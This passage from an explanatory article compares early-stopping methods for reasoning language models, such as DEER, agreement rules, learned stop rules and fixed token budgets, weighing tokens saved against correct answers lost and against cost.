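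The full ESTAR also trains the reasoning model to propose stopping points. Wang, Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on traces with a special stop token inserted at points where the forced answer already matched the final one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward early stops that gave the correct answer. When the trained model proposes a stop, the classifier checks whether to accept it, so the classifier runs only at those points instead of every few tokens.

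Compared with a model that had ordinary reinforcement learning, ESTAR reduced the average length across the two medical and two maths sets from 4,799 to 1,290 tokens, while accuracy fell from 74.9% to 74.2%. The largest improvement over the classifier alone was on MATH-500, where the average length fell from 2,019 tokens to 635. But the researchers also generated the fine-tuning data for the stop token from MATH-500, so the model may have already seen some of the test problems. On AIME 2025, ESTAR used more tokens than the classifier alone (3,788 against 3,045) and solved one more problem.

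### Redundancy between steps

All of these rules check for signs that the answer is ready. Min and colleagues distinguish this readiness from convergence of the reasoning, when new steps stop adding anything. PUMA, which uses redundancy between reasoning steps to decide when to stop, reduced token use by 26.2% in its developers' tests.

Redundancy could help where forced answers mislead. In Mo and colleagues' trigonometry example, an agreement rule would have stopped during the long run of zeros, but a rule that compared the steps might have detected that each one was new. However, a redundancy rule can also cut useful checks, because they often repeat material from the original calculation. In the clock example, listing the times when the hands meet gives the same result as the argument about laps, and a rule that treated the list as redundant would remove the only step that could have exposed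 a mistake.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Choosing the right moment to stop is of little use if the model keeps reasoning. The end-of-thinking token is text like any other, so inserting it makes an answer likely but doesn't guarantee one. Koh and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the model may continue its reasoning in the answer after the token is inserted.

One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons was NoThinking, a method that has a model skip its trace and go straight to the answer. If it worked perfectly, the output would contain only a short answer. The table shows the average length of the whole output on AIME 2024.

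| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, NoThinking | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, NoThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13,765 | 4,427 | 41.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10,859 | 7,337 | 70.0% | 26.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 10,821 | 10,859 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

QwQ-32B wrote as much as before and was just as accurate, so it almost certainly reasoned as usual in the part reserved for its answer. Qwen3-14B still wrote over 7,000 tokens, although its accuracy fell sharply. On GSM8K's easy problems, both R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-14B wrote fewer than 300 tokens. An instruction to stop seems least effective on hard problems, where stopping early could save the most tokens.

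QwQ-32B also did this without any intervention. In one example from Yang and colleagues, it solved a problem about an infinite sum, produced the end-of-thinking token, summarised its reasoning, and produced the token again before giving its answer. The researchers blame this behaviour for the failure of nearly all the other methods they tried on QwQ-32B. DEER's saving was also smallest for this model among the three they present in detail.

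The usual way to make a stopped model answer without further reasoning is to add an answer prefix. Wang, McInerney and colleagues added "Final answer:" when measuring accuracy, but their models still sometimes summarised the reasoning before answering. A more restrictive prefix leaves less room for that but may also lower accuracy. In the *VERS* experiment, stopping reduced accuracy less when the model could write its answer freely. If that is because the model kept reasoning as it wrote, then a stopping rule moves some reasoning tokens from the trace into the answer, where an operator who counts only the tokens before the stop will miss them.

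## What early stopping saves and what it loses

A stopping rule can end a trace thousands of tokens early and still save very little, because deciding when to stop also takes tokens. Gross saving counts only the reasoning that the rule cuts off, and net saving subtracts the tokens spent on the checks. If the full trace has B tokens, the rule stops it after s tokens, and the checks take p tokens, then

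gross saving = (B − s) / B

net saving = (B − s − p) / B.

Suppose a rule makes the model give a 32-token answer after every 64 tokens of reasoning and stops an 8,000-token trace after 5,000 tokens. Stopping early avoids 3,000 tokens of reasoning, or 37.5%, but the 78 forced answers use 2,496 tokens, so the net saving is only 504 tokens, or about 6%.

This is a worst case, because forced answers can be much shorter and a rule can check less often. Mo and colleagues measured a gap of 4 to 7 percentage points between gross and net saving for agreement rules that saved 10% to 20% net. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, cut off each forced answer at the first line break, which kept the average length between 4 and 11 tokens. Without that cut-off, some models added explanations, and the average rose to as much as 43 tokens. At 8 tokens each, the 78 answers in the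 example would take 624 tokens, and the net saving would be about 30%.

Checks can also use more tokens than they save. DEER makes the model write a trial answer at each "Wait". When Min and colleagues counted every token, DEER saved 21.5% with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 22.4% with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B it used 30.7% more tokens than the full traces. On GPQA Diamond, that model wrote more than four times as many tokens with DEER as without it.

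These figures leave out the text the model must reprocess. Each forced answer needs the question and all the reasoning so far as input. In the example, the 78 partial traces add up to about 197,000 tokens, almost 25 times the length of the full trace. Serving software can avoid most of this work by caching earlier computations. An API customer may have to pay to resend the text twice, once for the forced answer and once to resume the reasoning. Dong and colleagues estimate that a discounted, cached input token costs about 0.025 times as much as an output token. Even at that price, the repeated input in the example would cost as much as 9,700 output tokens, more than the whole trace.

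The overhead is smaller for operators who run their own models. When Dong and colleagues switched the cache off for Qwen3-8B, the time per generated token rose to at most 1.04 times that of full reasoning. The increase was small because a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text.

### A search for a safe agreement rule

Mo and colleagues searched for an agreement rule that saves tokens without losing much accuracy. They applied 3,520 rules to each of their saved traces, which cover 18 combinations of model, problem set and random seed. The rules varied in how many of the latest forced answers they compared (1 to 30), what share had to match (60%, 80% or all), how often they forced an answer, how early they could stop the reasoning, and which answers they counted.

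They set three gates in advance. To pass, a rule had to meet all three conditions in a row of this table:

| Gate | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest net saving | Combinations with a net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | at least 80% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | at least 80% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | at least 70% |

The researchers call the search preregistered, meaning that they fixed the rules and gates in their own repository, along with a hash that would reveal later changes. They did not deposit the plan with an independent registry.

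The researchers reserved a fifth of the problems, the development problems, for choosing a rule. None of the 3,520 rules passed any of the three gates on these problems. DEER passed all three, using a different confidence threshold for each.

| Rule | Accuracy lost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, largest saving with at most 1 point lost | 0.9 points | 0.2% |
| Agreement, smallest loss with at least 10% saved | 2.7 points | 10.9% |
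| Agreement, smallest loss with at least 20% saved | 6.2 points | 20.2% |
| DEER, threshold 0.995 | 0.33 points | 28.2% |
| DEER, threshold 0.99 | 1.03 points | 29.6% |
| DEER, threshold 0.97 | 2.75 points | 31.9% |
| DEER, threshold 0.95 | 5.87 points | 34.8% |

No agreement rule passed even when Mo and colleagues ignored the overhead of forcing answers, so that overhead doesn't explain why the rules failed. With it ignored, the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 2.1%.

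As the last row of the table shows, DEER fails every gate at a threshold of 0.95, the value that Yang and colleagues published. Its success here therefore depends on a stricter threshold, and also on a variant that returns the trial answer directly. A reproduction closer to the original method gained 0.8 points of accuracy with Qwen3-8B but lost 4.8 points with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The gates are also sensitive to a few problems. The development set has 100 problems from MATH500, eight from AMC23 and six from AIME24, and each of the 18 combinations has equal weight in the average. One extra wrong answer on AIME24 in one combination therefore lowers the average by 0.93 points, almost the full 1-point loss that the conservative gate allows. When each problem was weighted equally instead, 634 rules stayed within that limit, but the best of them saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

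The agreement rules did better on other problems. On the training problems, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of them also passed it on the test problems. Those 478 rules had a median loss of 4.5 points on the development problems but only 0.6 on the test problems. So some agreement rules work on some sets of problems, but nobody using this procedure could have picked one in advance. DEER's thresholds, chosen on the development problems, also worked on the test problems and on two other models. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DEER saved 32.4% and gained 0.24 points, and with R1-Distill-Llama-8B it saved 26.7% and lost 0.67.

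In an appendix, Mo and colleagues write that no setting of DEER passed the conservative gate either. This contradicts their main text and their table of thresholds, so it is probably left over from an earlier draft. All the problems they used come from competition mathematics, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

### Signal and timing

DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and in where it checks, so either difference could explain its success. Mo and colleagues tested all four combinations, measuring either agreement or confidence and checking either at fixed intervals or where the model changes direction. They used the 659 development traces that contain at least one change of direction.

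| Signal | Where it checks | Largest net saving with at most 1 point lost | Accuracy change at 10% saved | Accuracy change at 20% saved | Gates passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Fixed intervals | 0.2% | −2.7 | −6.2 | 0 |
| Agreement | Changes of direction | 3.9% | −3.8 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Confidence | Fixed intervals | 13.9% | +0.7 | −3.1 | 0 |
| Confidence | Changes of direction | 28.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 3 |

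Both differences affect the saving. At the same saving, agreement rules lost more accuracy when they checked at changes of direction than when they checked at fixed intervals. Using confidence instead of agreement improved accuracy in every comparison. Checking confidence at fixed intervals nearly passed the conservative gate, which requires token savings in 80% of combinations, but it saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 (78%).

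The agreement rule's extra chances to make a mistake don't explain the gap either. Checking every 64 tokens gives it a median of 54 possible stopping points per trace, compared with 10 for DEER. But with a check every 512 tokens, there were only seven possible stopping points per trace, and the agreement rule that lost the least accuracy still lost 1.57 points while saving 1.65%.

### DEER on newer models

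Results from other models are less favourable to DEER. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten stopping methods on saved traces from five models, using default settings for the methods that need no training. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths and science questions.

| Model | Full trace | DEER | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
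| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 29.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 29.7% |

The losses range from 1.7 to 11.6 points, which is consistent with the 5.87-point loss that Mo and colleagues found at the 0.95 threshold. A stricter threshold would probably reduce the losses. DEER's advantage over Liu and Wang's agreement rule was also small here. DEER was 1.0 to 3.2 points more accurate with four models and slightly less accurate with Gemma, but it had the better combined score for accuracy and tokens with all five.

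DEER did worse on TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two sets of questions that test whether models repeat falsehoods. With DEER, Qwen3.5-4B answered 46.5% of them correctly, compared with 56.9% after full reasoning and 52.4% with no reasoning. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20b gained 1.8 points and Qwen3.5-9B lost 8.5. Rules that rely on a short trial answer are poorly suited to programs, because the first 20 tokens often contain only standard opening lines. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave the methods longer trial answers, so each check takes more compute.

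Even when the answer is right, a shortened trace may support it less well. The researchers had another language model grade how well the reasoning justified the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Among correct answers, traces shortened by DEER scored 3.6 to 27.0 points lower than full traces, depending on the model and the questions. These grades are an imperfect measure, and they don't show whether the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. But missing steps make it harder for a reader to check the answer.

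### Correct answers lost and gained

Average accuracy hides which way the answers change. Let L be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with its full trace but not when stopped early, and let G be the share for which the reverse is true. Then

loss of accuracy = L − G.

A stopping rule that turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A rule that turns 1% from right to wrong and none from wrong to right lowers it by the same amount, but the first rule changes whether the answer is correct on nine times as many questions.

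Mo and colleagues counted these changes for a rule that needs 12 matching forced answers and saves 32% of the tokens. It stopped 2,045 traces, 216 of them on an answer that the model would later have abandoned:

- In 155 cases, the model would have moved from a wrong answer to the right one, so stopping lost a correct answer.
- In 45 cases, it would have moved from one wrong answer to another.
- In 16 cases, it would have given up a correct answer, so stopping gained one.

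Stopping early lost almost ten correct answers for each one it gained. Some imbalance is inevitable, because more than 90% of the traces ended correctly, so there were far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The count also leaves out traces that hit the token limit before finishing. If those count as wrong, the rule gained 57 correct answers instead of 16. Counted the same way, the stricter rule that needs 30 matching answers gained 39 and lost 30, but it saved only 8% of the tokens.

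Further reasoning does more harm on some questions than on others. Nguyen and colleagues examined cases where one stopping method gave a correct answer and other methods stopped later in the same trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME 2026 problems but 13.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Chance explains some of these later errors, because the researchers sampled each answer at random. To account for this, they also sampled eight answers at each of several random points in a trace. Drops in accuracy from earlier to later points exceeded those expected from chance by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

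A rule that always stopped at the right moment could be more accurate than full reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the possible gain by choosing, for each question, the shortest of several token budgets that gives a correct answer. This raises gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on maths and science from 82.4% to 89.4%. The estimate is too optimistic as a target because the model gets several attempts at each question, and the question counts as solved if any of them succeeds. On a question with two options, a few guesses will usually include the right one.

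### Fixed token budgets

Dong and colleagues compare a learned stopping rule with a fixed budget, which cuts every trace at the same length. They ask whether the learned rule saves more when both must keep the share of lost correct answers, L, at or below 5%. The learned rule can stop a trace at up to 14 points, based on eight features that include the model's confidence in its forced answer, how long that answer has stayed the same, and the number of tokens so far.

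To enforce the limit, the researchers try each budget and each threshold on calibration questions with known answers. If a budget or threshold loses k of n questions, they calculate how likely k or fewer losses would be at a true loss rate of 5%, and accept that setting only if the probability is low enough. With no losses, the probability is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59, so an operator needs at least 59 calibration questions to approve any early stop at this level.

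The researchers ran 15 combinations of four models and five question sets. The table gives the tokens saved with Qwen3-32B, after subtracting those used for the forced answers, and includes a rule based only on agreement.

| Questions | Fixed budget | Learned rule | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 50.6% | 23.8% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% | 8.8% |
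| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% | 26.8% |

Across all 15 combinations, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and the learned rule 22.7%. The agreement rule saved less than the fixed budget in every case except GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B. Much of what a stopping rule saves relative to full traces might therefore also come from a single cut-off, which needs no training and one forced answer per question.

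The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice set, because the models get 18% to 41% of its questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on those questions cannot lose a correct answer, and a fixed budget cuts every long trace. Rules that stop only on a clear signal can let the model keep reasoning on questions it will get wrong, as EAT did on many GPQA questions.

GPQA Diamond also has many questions that the models get wrong, but on one in ten of the questions they eventually answer correctly, the forced answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. A fixed budget has to be long enough for those questions, whereas the learned rule can stop earlier on the others.

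The choice also depends on how much a forced answer costs. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the learned rule loses its lead once a repeated input token costs more than about 8% of an output token. At 25%, which is plausible for an API without caching, the rule with 14 checks saves nothing, while the fixed budget still saves 23.6%.

Neither method is safe on a new kind of question. Dong and colleagues calibrated each method on one set of questions and used it on another, and with both methods the losses exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, a budget calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. Recalibrating on the new questions brought the average losses back under the limit in every case. To detect these losses, the operator has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers, since the stopped traces don't show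 what the model would have answered.

### Deadlines, instructions and effort settings

An operator can also ask a model to reason less, in the prompt or through a setting the developer trained into it. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) test whether this gives a better answer by a deadline or only makes the model finish sooner. They compare two runs on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run has finished by then, they use its answer. Otherwise, they force it to answer at that point.

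Stating a token limit in the prompt had little effect on when the answer was ready. It shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12% to 17%, but accuracy at the same deadline barely changed on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The size of the limit also had little effect on trace length. As the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median trace on GPQA Diamond grew only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

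An instruction to be concise and give a usable answer early helped more under a tight deadline than a looser one. At 512 tokens, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of runs that had already finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Accuracy was also 2.7 points higher with the instruction in pairs where neither run had finished, so it seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning too. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1.0 point, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

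Without a deadline, instructions of this kind can greatly reduce accuracy on hard problems. Min and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking a word limit, which cut its token use by 55.5% but lowered its average accuracy on five difficult benchmarks from 81.7% to 54.3%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, none of which sets a target length. Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b finish at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort trace on the same question to the same length. Running the models at lower effort was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than cutting the high-effort trace.

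The comparison favours the lower setting because it is made at the point where the lower-effort run stopped. At a fixed deadline of 512 tokens, low effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points, and most of that lead came from cases where the low-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When neither had finished, there was no clear difference. Lower effort seems to help because the model finishes sooner, and there is little sign that it makes more progress per token. High effort can still be more accurate when there is time to finish.

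Lower-effort answers can also be overconfident. In 21% to 36% of them, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort traces cut at the same length. An operator who ran the model at low effort and repeated only the uncertain questions at high effort would miss many of these errors. Carlon and colleagues did not compare effort settings with a rule such as DEER. They also tested only open-weight models, so the effort settings of commercial models may behave differently.

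### Training for shorter traces

Developers can also train a model to reason less. AdaptThink-7B is a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained with reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy questions. Dong and colleagues compared it with the better of their two stopping methods, applied to the original model.

| Questions | Original accuracy | AdaptThink accuracy | AdaptThink saving | Accuracy with early stopping | Early stopping saving |
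|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4% | 36.4% | 86.0% | 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9% | 56.3% | 86.8% | 24.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7% | 19.6% | 55.9% | 28.5% |

Training was clearly better than early stopping on the two maths sets, where AdaptThink saved about twice as many tokens and was slightly more accurate than the original model. On MMLU-Pro, it saved fewer tokens than early stopping. Its accuracy fell by only one point, but 9.5% of all questions changed from right to wrong, so about 8.5% must have changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two runs of the same model. A stopping rule keeps the original trace up to the cut, which leaves less room for such variation.

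Early stopping needs no retraining, and an operator can set a limit on the answers it loses. The operator can also apply it to a model already trained to write shorter traces, though the savings would not simply add up, because training may have removed the same tokens that a stopping rule would cut.

### When the saving is worth the errors

Whether a saving is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens and the value of a correct answer. If early stopping saves N tokens per question at a price of c dollars per token and lowers accuracy by d, it pays only if a correct answer is worth less than

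V = cN / d.

Suppose early stopping saves 500 tokens per question, at $10 per million tokens, and lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. Over 100 questions, the operator saves 50 cents and loses two correct answers, so stopping early is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than 25 cents. At the $50 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra's output, that limit would be $1.25.

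These hypothetical savings are close to some measured ones. The learned rule from Dong and colleagues saved about 475 tokens per question with Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. At $10 per million tokens, using the rule pays only if a correct answer is worth less than 16 cents. With Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the rule saved about 1,090 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so the limit is 44 cents.

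Stopping early pays only if a correct answer is worth less than a certain limit, and that limit can be very different for the first tokens saved and the last. In the search by Mo and colleagues, DEER's strictest passing threshold saved 28.2% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. On an 8,000-token trace at the same token price, stopping early at that threshold pays if a correct answer is worth less than about $6.80, although a loss this small is hard to measure on so few problems. Loosening the threshold from 0.995 to 0.97 saves another 296 tokens but loses another 2.42 points, so the extra step pays only if a correct answer is worth less than 12 cents.

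The calculation assumes that a wrong answer has no value but does no harm. If a wrong answer does damage, as an incorrect drug dose would, V has to include that damage, and early stopping becomes harder to justify. The calculation also ignores users' waiting time, which early stopping reduces. When Dong and colleagues served MMLU-Pro questions with Qwen3-8B, nine in ten responses arrived within 139 seconds with full reasoning, 63 seconds with the learned rule and 48 seconds with a fixed budget. For a user waiting for the answer, the time saved may be worth far more than half a cent.
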